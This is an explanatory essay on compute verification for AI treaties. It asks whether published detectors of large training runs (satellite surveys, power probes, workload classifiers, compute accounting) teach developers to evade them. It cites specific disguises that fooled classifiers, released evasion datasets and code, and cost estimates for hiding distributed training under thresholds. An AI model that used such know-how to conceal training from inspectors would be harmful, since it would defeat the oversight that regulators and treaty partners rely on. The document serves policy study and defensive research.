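# Does research on detecting large AI training runs teach developers to evade detection?

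## How large training runs are detected, and what a detector reveals

Detecting a large AI training run means establishing, without relying on the developer's word, that somebody is using a great many computer chips to build an AI model. This has become a practical problem because several laws, and many proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI, set thresholds based on the amount of compute (processing work, or the chips that do it) that goes into a model. These rules do little against a dishonest developer unless somebody can check the compute used, which researchers call verification. Verification researchers have to work out what reveals a training run, and they mostly publish their findings, so a developer who wants to hide a run can read them as easily as a regulator can.

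### Training, and why it is hard to do quietly

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), compares the output with the desired output, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats these steps with new batches, often for months. When people later use the finished model, which is called inference, the chips do only forward passes and the parameters don't change.

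Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. A training step therefore takes roughly three times the arithmetic of an inference step on the same data, and the extra arithmetic uses energy.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, and the best-known one is 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip the field usually uses for comparison, is rated at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand would need 58 days. A real run would take longer because chips rarely operate at full speed.

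A frontier run (one at the scale of the most capable models) takes a lot of hardware in one place, or in a few well-connected places. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and practically all of that power turns into heat that the operator has to remove. The chips must also exchange results constantly, which takes unusually fast network links. According to *AI data centers*, a running survey by the research group Epoch AI, the biggest sites use far more power, as much as small cities, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

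### Three places to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods of detecting violations by whose cooperation each one requires. Its categories roughly correspond to detection from outside the facility, inside it, and on the chip.

Arms-control specialists use the term national technical means for monitoring methods that require nobody's permission. Wasil and colleagues list five: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. Epoch AI has used public sources alone to identify AI data centres and estimate their capacity. According to its *Methodology*, analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling equipment, row of backup generators and electrical substation, then count and measure the fans to estimate cooling capacity. At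 a Google site in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses similar methods, along with company disclosures, to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (its computing capacity, expressed as a number of H100s).

The owners of these sites were mostly not trying to hide them. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

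Inspectors can enter a site only with the consent of the government concerned. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. As nuclear precedents, they cite the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, and the tamper-evident seals that international inspectors put on nuclear material. Inspectors could also leave instruments on site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chip can detect, within a day, most training runs hidden among declared inference.

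Inspectors can also check a site's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors re-run a sample of that work on computers both sides trust and see whether the results match. Then they add up the chip-hours, and the site passes if too few are unexplained for a prohibited run.

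The share of chip-hours that inspectors must account for depends on the threshold. At rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 14 million H100-hours, and a site with 10,000 H100s supplies about 88 million hours in a year. Inspectors who can account for more than 84% of those hours have therefore ruled out such a run. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they must account for more than 98%, which is much harder to do with a power meter and a sample of records.

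Wasil and colleagues list location tracking and automatic reporting of prohibited use as methods that work on the chip itself. Nvidia set a commercial precedent for automatic reporting when it sold graphics chips whose built-in software could recognise cryptocurrency mining. A more modest approach uses telemetry, the readings a chip already produces about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took nine such readings once a second, with no access to the developer's code or data, and fed them to a workload classifier, a program that infers from measurements whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. It was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of chip, though it did worse on some of the disguised workloads. The result also assumes that the chip's owner cannot tamper with the readings, which is a large assumption on today's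 chips.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six sets of methods that could each, if fully built, verify compliance without help from the others, so that if one failed the rest would still work. The six sets cover only activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main drawback, according to Baker and colleagues |
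|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough, and replacing them is expensive |
| Network taps | Devices that copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and the like, plus re-running declared work | Technical problems remain open, and the margins of error are wide |
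| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal something without meaning to | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, cyber operations, intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The table leaves out satellite images and workload classifiers. Baker and colleagues count both as supplements, because neither can finish any part of the job alone or because a determined party could plainly get round them. Satellite surveys and classifiers are still among the few methods that people have tried, while most of the sturdier technical options exist only as designs. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially, and they think the layers that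 depend on people could start soonest.

### Finding a hidden site, checking a known one

Each of these methods helps either to find compute that nobody has declared or to check that a declared data centre is doing what its owner claims. A network tap cannot find a hidden building, because somebody has to find the building before installing the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which sets out a design for such taps, excludes the search for undeclared compute from its scope. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but very little about which programs run inside.

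Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden sites. They estimate that satellites can reliably spot facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Below that size, the cooling equipment no longer looks unusual and the electricity bills resemble those of ordinary businesses. The satellite estimate rests largely on a single open-source project, whose classifier caught every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites than public researchers can.

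Detecting small facilities matters more when a rule's compute threshold is low. At rated speed, a thousand H100s would take more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a rule with that threshold can still work if detectors miss some small facilities. The same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because so few companies can make the chips. One firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one supplies the most advanced lithography machines. New chips are therefore fairly easy to follow from the factory, but existing ones are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the data Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They guess that much of the remainder is traceable too, leaving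 something like a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though they doubt that even a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to conceal.

Among the researchers who write on detection, Scher, Thiergart and Rahman have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory. Such groups have reason to hope that verification is feasible, so I find Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism about small hidden sites more credible than an equally confident optimistic finding would be.

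### Rules and diplomacy in December 2026

No treaty verifies training runs today, and the laws that mention training compute rely on developers' own figures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 also set a federal reporting threshold at 10^26, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical means of checking whether a developer's compute figures were accurate or whether it had disclosed every relevant run.

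Proposed treaties go much further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify numerical limits. Their caps on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest proposal would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

Researchers are publishing the strengths and weaknesses of detectors well before any inspectorate exists to use them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House prefers to call "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on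 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but no written statement included this. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What a detector gives away

In this debate, evasion means acting deliberately to keep a prohibited or undeclared training run from being noticed. A published detector might help developers do this in several ways, some more useful than others.

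Detection research can reveal which signals matter. Readers of Epoch AI's account learn that analysts count fans, and readers of Rahman and Tajdari learn that energy use helps to separate training from inference. But knowing about a signal doesn't mean a developer can suppress it. For example, training still takes more energy than inference, even if the developer knows that analysts look at energy use.

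Detection research can also reveal how sensitive an instrument is. Examples include the 10-megawatt figure for satellites and the share of chip-hours that an accounting scheme can leave unexplained. An evader could try to stay below such a limit, but the limit describes a public tool. A government's own instruments may be better, so a developer who plans around the published number could still be detected.

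Research can also identify the kinds of chip or workload on which a detector gives the wrong answer. This is probably the information an evader would most like to have, but the detector's designers also need it to repair the detector. For that reason, Wasil and colleagues call for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a verification scheme. Whether a published failure helps the evader or the designer more depends on who can act on it sooner and whether it can be fixed.

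## The case that detection research helps evaders

The argument against publishing detection research is that evaders may learn more from a paper than inspectors do. Publication would then make detection less effective, whatever the researchers intended.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent the misuse. They noted that somebody who studies the design of a detection system may learn how to avoid it. One of their examples is Grover, a 2019 model that generated fake news articles. Its creators also built a detector, and when they removed every article the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available. Their example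 involves text, but the same logic applies to a classifier of chip workloads.

### Four kinds of help

Naming the signals to suppress is probably the least useful way a published detector can help an evader, because the main signals are obvious to any data-centre engineer. Every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation has offered the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. They also cite Patel and colleagues, who were only trying to plan electricity use in Microsoft's Azure cloud when they found in 2023 that training and inference draw power differently there. But a paper can still reveal which of these signals inspectors rely on, so the evader doesn't have to disguise them all. Knowing what the other side watched helped India hide its preparations for nuclear tests from American satellites in 1998.

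A published detection rate also lets a developer estimate the chance of getting caught. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it only on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a disguised run on the same chips would take roughly 1.4 to 3.2 times as long. These figures would mostly show an evader that disguising training is slow and usually fails, so publishing a good detection rate may deter evasion as well as inform it.

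The same paper reports a failure, which is more useful to an evader. The detector caught the remaining one of the four disguises only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the AI model. A developer without an evasion method of its own now knows which disguise to try first. Gargiulo and Kulp also reported that an extra rule raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%.

Researchers can also give evaders a copy of the detector to practise against. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. In their tests, evaders who knew how the classifier worked escaped an earlier version up to 94% of the time, until retraining fixed the weakness. Yet Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier publicly. A regulator would presumably run a different version, so the public copy's value to evaders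 depends on how similar the two are. Practising in private also keeps an evader's failed attempts hidden from inspectors.

### What is worth most to an evader

Research releases differ greatly in how much work they save an evader, and general ideas save the least. For example, Wasil and colleagues published a table that briefly lists ways around each of their five outside methods, such as satellite images and customs records. An experienced smuggler could have written most of it, and carrying out any of these evasions would still take money, people and time.

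A measured error rate is somewhat more useful, since it helps a developer decide whether to attempt evasion, though not how to do it. A described weakness is more useful still because the developer doesn't have to search for it. Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problems in chip security, network taps and analog sensors so that other researchers will work on them, but developers can also learn from such a list where those methods don't yet work. They list no open problems for whistleblowers, interviews or national intelligence, which they say is partly because their research is unclassified.

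Working code and datasets help evaders most. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training, and put the source code for the disguises in a public repository. They also invite other researchers to defeat the classifier and publish their methods. Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings, 680 of them of disguised training, and describe them as "a dataset for developing and testing stronger evasion mechanisms". They intend the dataset for researchers, but anyone can download it.

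*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) has an online simulator that estimates how much a developer would have to spend on hardware to exceed a given compute threshold without registering any of that hardware. The estimates are $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Users can change the assumptions to get their own estimates. The estimates are less certain at the top of the range, because the largest published run of the kind Rahman models used about 200 times less compute than 10^26 FLOP.

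This ranking fits a small evader better than a large one. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a finding but couldn't have produced it themselves. Released code therefore matters most to less capable actors, since the others can rebuild it from the paper. A company that can train a model with 10^26 FLOP would have little trouble rebuilding either classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments took about 117 chip-hours, which a single eight-chip server supplies in 15 hours, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings total a little over two hours. The description of a weakness may well help such a company more than the code, because finding the weakness took longer than the rest of the work.

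Who benefits therefore depends on the threshold. Only a rich developer or a state could afford a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. On Rahman's figures, a small company could afford one of 10^24 FLOP, and it would have more use for free tools.

### One gap is enough

Inspectors have to block every method of evasion, because a developer needs only one that works. On this argument, even a modest paper is dangerous if it describes a single weakness and inspectors fail to fix that weakness.

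Gargiulo and Kulp's results give the argument some support. Their detector worked well on AI models it had not been trained on, but much less well on a disguise it had not been trained on. It caught the hardest disguise 86% to 100% of the time when its training included examples of that disguise on other models, and 48% to 88% of the time when it did not. A developer who invents a new disguise might therefore evade detection more often than the average detection rate suggests.

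The best reply is that a hidden run has to get past several detectors at once, so knowing about a gap in one of them helps much less. Wasil and colleagues compare the detectors to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. Even if each of six independent detectors missed half of all hidden runs, only one run in 64 would get past all six.

Evading one detector can also increase the risk of being caught by another. Rahman notes that whistleblower programmes, inspections and financial intelligence have more chances to expose a run the longer it lasts. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested make a run last longer, so an evader who uses them to hide from the power probe gives colleagues more time to report the run.

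This assumes that the detectors fail independently, but some fail together. If nobody has found the site, the power meter, the network tap and the chip's signed record all miss it, and the chance of evading every detector rises from one in 64 to one in eight. The argument for layered detection is therefore convincing for declared data centres but much weaker for undeclared ones, where the evader may need only one gap.

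Governments may also refuse some of the layers. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, each additional assurance measure may expose strategically valuable information, so improving one part of verification can make another worse. A negotiated agreement could easily end up with two or three layers, and a published weakness in any of them would then matter more.

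### Publication is permanent

Researchers can withhold a result now and publish it later, but they can't take it back once it's published. Nobody knows yet which detectors a future inspectorate will use or whom it will have to catch, which seems a good reason to wait before publishing.

A published description of a disguise is permanent, but it can go out of date. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, so a description of it would be of little use against the new version.

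But retraining fixes software, and some detectors depend on hardware. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which would have had to happen building by building. A flaw in the security features of AI chips could be similarly hard to fix if it meant replacing the chips. The permanence of publication therefore matters much more when a paper describes a flaw in a chip than when it describes an error in a classifier.

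### Five thousand engineers

Large AI developers have far more people than the verification field does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed for six prominent AI models, and from this they estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. They describe verification research as nascent, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of further work.

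The two classifier studies of 2026 had two authors each, and the same names recur across this research. Kulp also worked on the six-layer report with Baker, Rahman also built the simulator, and Scher co-wrote both the draft treaty and the 2024 survey of methods. When one of these papers describes a weakness, many more people could exploit it than could work on fixing it.

A developer can't put 5,000 engineers to work on a secret, though. Anyone who helps hide a run could report it, so the team has to stay small. A ban would also drive people away. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that if an agreement made frontier AI research illegal, the effort going into it would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. Applied to 5,000 people, that would leave 50 to 500. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and a determined state could keep more of its researchers.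 Governments that signed such an agreement would presumably also hire more verifiers.

AI systems can do much of the work, which weakens this reply. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect, and notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A secret project could then grow without adding potential whistleblowers. Verifiers can use AI too, but the developers they monitor are likely to have the best models. I think this imbalance in resources is the most durable part of the case against publishing.

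### Who makes this argument

People who write about monitoring compute imply that detection research helps evaders more often than they argue for it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to making the argument. It restricts research that would "undermine verification" and forbids governments to assist or share prohibited research, including by publishing it. Its examples, however, are training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or stay under the compute limits. These are ways to evade detection, whereas Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises in order to detect them. The treaty's Research Controls division would have to decide how to treat a study like theirs.

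In his 2026 paper, Scher writes that certain research would endanger the verification system and that governments might also want to prohibit it. He leaves it to others to decide which research, though his 28 possible mechanisms include reviewing some research before publication. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) call research on verifying compute workloads "dual-use", but they have a different concern, that governments could use the technology to monitor and control chips too closely.

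None of these writers argues against publishing a study of detection because it would help evaders, and some have helped to publish weaknesses. Rahman thanks Scher for extensive feedback on the paper in which he estimated that violating Scher's own draft treaty would cost $1.6 million. Rahman used the finding to propose a stricter registration rule, and concluded that chip registries combined with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work would make such training runs detectable again. In his impact statement, he describes the paper as identifying potential governance failures and investigating solutions, but he doesn't mention who else might use the simulator.

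## The case for studying and publishing weaknesses in the open

People who favour open publication mostly accept that evaders read the papers too. They argue that a detector is of little use if it works only while evaders know nothing about it, and that governments should learn about that weakness before they rely on the detector.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret shared by sender and recipient, has to stay hidden. An army can't hide a method that thousands of officers use, but it can change a captured key quickly.

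Cryptographers still work this way. When the US standards agency NIST wanted a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it published 15 candidate designs and invited everybody to attack them. The winner, AES, now protects much of the world's internet traffic. By contrast, the US government classified the cipher in the Clipper chip, which it proposed in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while keeping the ability to listen in. A year later Matt Blaze, who later published the weakness in master-key locks, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. The flaw was in the listening mechanism, the part of the chip most like a detector.

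The principle carries over only in part, because a detector has no single key. The rules that a workload classifier learns don't work as one, even if they stay secret. A good key is a random number, so knowing it doesn't help anyone predict its replacement. If a classifier were stolen and a regulator retrained it, the new one would probably be close to the old one, because the chips would still behave as before.

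Random checks work much like a secret key, because a detector can publish its method and still keep the choice of checks unpredictable. In the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors re-run a sample of a site's recorded work. At the H100's top rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 16% of a year's chip-hours on a site with 10,000 H100s. Suppose the operator covers the run with false records, and inspectors re-run 20 equal slices of chip-time chosen at random. The chance that all 20 miss the false records is 0.84^20, or about 3%. Inspectors will therefore catch the operator about 97% of the time, even if it knows the whole procedure, including the number 20, as long as it can't predict which slices they will pick.

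Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 FLOP at the same speed would use 1.6% of the hours, so 20 checks would find it about 27% of the time, and inspectors would need about 190 checks to reach 95%. All these figures assume that re-running a false record always exposes it. At half the speed, the H100's rating for more precise 16-bit arithmetic, a run would use twice as many hours and be easier to catch.

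The operator must also be unable to rewrite the records once it knows which ones the inspectors want. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites readers to find its mistakes, proposes preventing this with hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if the data changes. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between chips and give the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors then choose at random which pieces of the underlying record to check, and the operator has to produce data that matches the hashes.

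The same draft uses random checks to reverse the argument that an evader needs only one gap. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying until something works, but a state secretly breaking a treaty has to stay hidden every time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain.

A mismatched hash might be caused by cheating or by a faulty memory chip, and an evader can always blame the chip. Under the draft, the parties would therefore test for false alarms beforehand and agree on how an investigation would proceed. Without such a procedure, the 97% chance of a mismatch would deter evaders less, because a mismatch would lead to an argument rather than exposure.

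### Rivals want to inspect the inspector

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and American inspectors wanted to install a device in a Chinese data centre. China would worry that the device might copy a model's parameters and send them to the US government. It would refuse to switch on the device until its own engineers had examined it, and the United States would insist on the same for Chinese devices at American sites. China's engineers would then know how the device worked, so keeping the design unpublished would hide it from other people but not from the Chinese government, which would be best placed to exploit it.

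This is the strongest argument for openness, because mutual distrust is the reason for building these detectors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification so that "mutually distrustful parties" can reach agreements. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* goes further, arguing that if a mechanism is fully open source and demonstrably reveals nothing that its subject may legitimately withhold, then the subject's "refusal to submit to that verification is a confession".

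That seems too strong, because a government may fear the inspectors more than the device. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued, in work summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, that the access that reassures one side can also show it the other's vulnerabilities, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Publishing a detector's design doesn't limit what inspectors might see when they come to install it.

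The argument also applies only to detectors that need the inspected party's consent. The United States doesn't have to show China how its satellite images are processed or which engineers are talking to the CIA. Domestic regulation doesn't depend on consent either, because a company can't demand to examine its own government's methods before it obeys. The US tax authority, for instance, keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit.

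### What inspectors should assume an evader knows

Rahman and Tajdari gave their evader full knowledge of the classifier only in the last of five rounds. They called this a "disaster scenario" and compared it to theft. A critic who had recently begun working on compute verification replied online that nobody would have to steal the classifier, because under an agreement between states that distrust each other, each side would receive it as a condition of signing. The critic concluded that researchers should treat full knowledge as the baseline.

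The dispute affects which number best represents the detector's performance. Rahman and Tajdari lead with its accuracy across all their tests, which was much higher than its detection rate for some disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked. If the critic is right, negotiators should plan around the lower detection rates.

Both sides may be right about different evaders. Rahman and Tajdari describe a cloud tenant, who rents chips and hides training from the company that owns them, and a hardware operator, who owns the data centre and hides training from an outside regulator. A cloud company has no reason to show customers its classifier, so a tenant would have to steal it. An operator backed by a government that signed the treaty would probably already have a copy.

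Even Rahman and Tajdari's disaster scenario may understate the risk from such an operator. Their evader studied the previous round's version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari then retrained the classifier and tested the new version on disguises designed to beat the old one. A treaty partner with inspection rights could study each new version as well.

The critic proposes looking for signals that are expensive to fake instead of relying on secret rules, while keeping the timing of measurements and the choice of samples secret. Evasion would still be possible. The critic admits that the cost may deter a company that wants to make money, but that somebody preparing a catastrophe may be willing to pay and wait. Against that kind of evader, the critic puts more trust in tracking chips and being able to switch them off.

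### Publishing the gap with the repair

Wasil and colleagues suggest a routine for finding weaknesses. Researchers imagine how an adversary might hide a run, work out which verification methods would catch it, and then take the adversary's side again. Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds followed much the same pattern with real chips.

The same exercise can be done on paper. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers developers who split a large run into smaller jobs so that no single job crosses a reporting threshold. The term "structuring" comes from finance, where it means breaking up a large payment to avoid a bank's reporting rules. The paper proposes that cloud companies, much as banks do, verify who their customers are, record the size and duration of each job and the data it exchanges, and share anonymised reports on the large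 ones. A program would then add up the jobs that might belong together and flag any customer whose total is too high.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise wouldn't help much, because a developer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the compute that training needs. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. A frontier run typically takes about 100 days. Even if evasion remains possible, they count their detection scheme as a success when it stretches a hidden run to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

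The paper makes an argument and includes no experiment, so it reports no detection rate. The argument depends on fewer than ten cloud companies being able to host a frontier run, and on those companies sharing information across borders, which they do only in part today. A developer with its own data centre would escape the scheme altogether because it wouldn't be a cloud customer.

Seferis and Fist also published the one case in which they expect their method to fail, a future advance in training across separate sites. When they wrote, published demonstrations of such training were about a thousand times smaller than a frontier run. They advise government institutes to follow the research closely and say that chips may eventually have to certify what they run. Publishing this weakness helps regulators know what to watch for and gives evaders little that isn't already in the training literature.

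Loopholes in legal definitions are easier to fix. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) pointed out that laws with compute thresholds don't make clear how to count compute, so developers can choose a method that suits them. They published this problem along with seven principles for an accounting standard that would be harder to game.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found a gap of this kind in its own draft treaty, which requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, published on 9 April 2026, explains that the treaty's definition of a cluster left one type of secret training feasible. The treaty already prohibited this training, but inspectors would have had trouble proving a violation. The post includes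 an amended definition that also counts a cluster's memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces it to use five times as many sites.

MIRI writes that the amendment "closes" the loophole, which overstates the effect, since a rich evader could pay double. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of small installations, any technician might talk, and an inspection of one site might lead to the others. MIRI announced the gap and the amendment together while the full report was still forthcoming, and invited people to get in touch if they wanted to discuss the findings before then.

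The most recent example is *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, in which Lifland (2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to improving their models, to safety research and to serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants companies to slow down. He noted that such an audit can fail if the auditors believe a false account of the compute they can see, or if the company uses compute they can't see.

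A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out the scheme in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen listed at least seven attacks and concluded that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They warned that some of the attacks that worry them most can happen without anybody intending to deceive, because staff have an incentive to describe borderline work in whichever way is convenient. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead them.

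An audit with a 6% margin could verify a slowdown but couldn't rule out a prohibited training run. Dean and Larsen discuss a 15% cap on the share of compute that goes to improving models, compared with 64% in their example of a company that isn't slowing down. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is still far below 64%. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips. At the H100's top rated speed, those would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, or about 20 days with 16-bit arithmetic.

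Nobody has yet tried to break the 6% estimate. In a blog post with the same title a day later, Larsen and Dean wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent and that they were "not very confident in any given detail". They hope companies will voluntarily build and stress-test the audits, so that a later law could adopt a process whose faults people already know.

### Gaps that outlast their repairs

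The main objection is that a gap can stay open long after it is published. Rewriting a definition is quick, but Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build chips with the certification that might cover their failure case. An evader could complete seven to fourteen 100-day frontier runs in that time. Wasil and colleagues point out that chips already in circulation would still lack the new features, so governments would have to retrofit them or phase them out.

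Defenders of publication reply that nobody depends on these detectors yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, judged on 1 December that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Publishing a flaw in a power meter doesn't help anyone hide a run if no inspector has installed the meter. MIRI could also fix a gap in its draft treaty by editing a sentence, whereas amending a treaty in force would normally need the agreement of the other parties, perhaps including one that was using the gap.

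This reply gets weaker as an agreement gets closer. If a flaw becomes public in 2026 and takes four years to repair, it would still affect a treaty signed in 2028 for two years. But negotiators could exclude the affected chips or add another kind of check if they knew about the flaw. Otherwise, they would sign believing that the detector worked. Leaving the flaw unpublished would help them only if the other side hadn't found it either. *A system overview* assumes instead that a state can build a replica of the inspectors' equipment and rehearse attacks on it in secret.

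To avoid slow chip repairs, the draft proposes monitoring equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, without modifying the chips. The equipment would use mostly parts already on sale and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These are design goals, and the devices would need guards and cameras to protect them from tampering.

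Some weaknesses can be fixed only by people who have no reason to fix them. Rahman and Tajdari list what current chips would need before inspectors could trust readings from them: a protected way to take the readings, a signature that proves where they came from, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Retraining can't supply any of these. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, would have to build them in, and nothing currently requires it to.

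## Partial disclosure: publishing the method while keeping some details secret

Researchers can explain how a detector works and how often it succeeds while withholding the details that would save an evader the most work. They can also decide who sees those details, and when. A team that has built a workload classifier might publish its design and detection rates, share its recordings of disguised training with vetted researchers, and never release the version that inspectors use.

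Withholding details has two drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a detection rate without the recordings behind it, and a government would be unwise to base a treaty on a number nobody has checked. The details also may not stay secret. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

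### What publication does for each side

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the GPT-2 case and list questions for deciding when disclosure does more good than harm. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have learned the same thing without the paper, and whether each group could use what it read. They also ask how many people would start working on a fix, whether a fix exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

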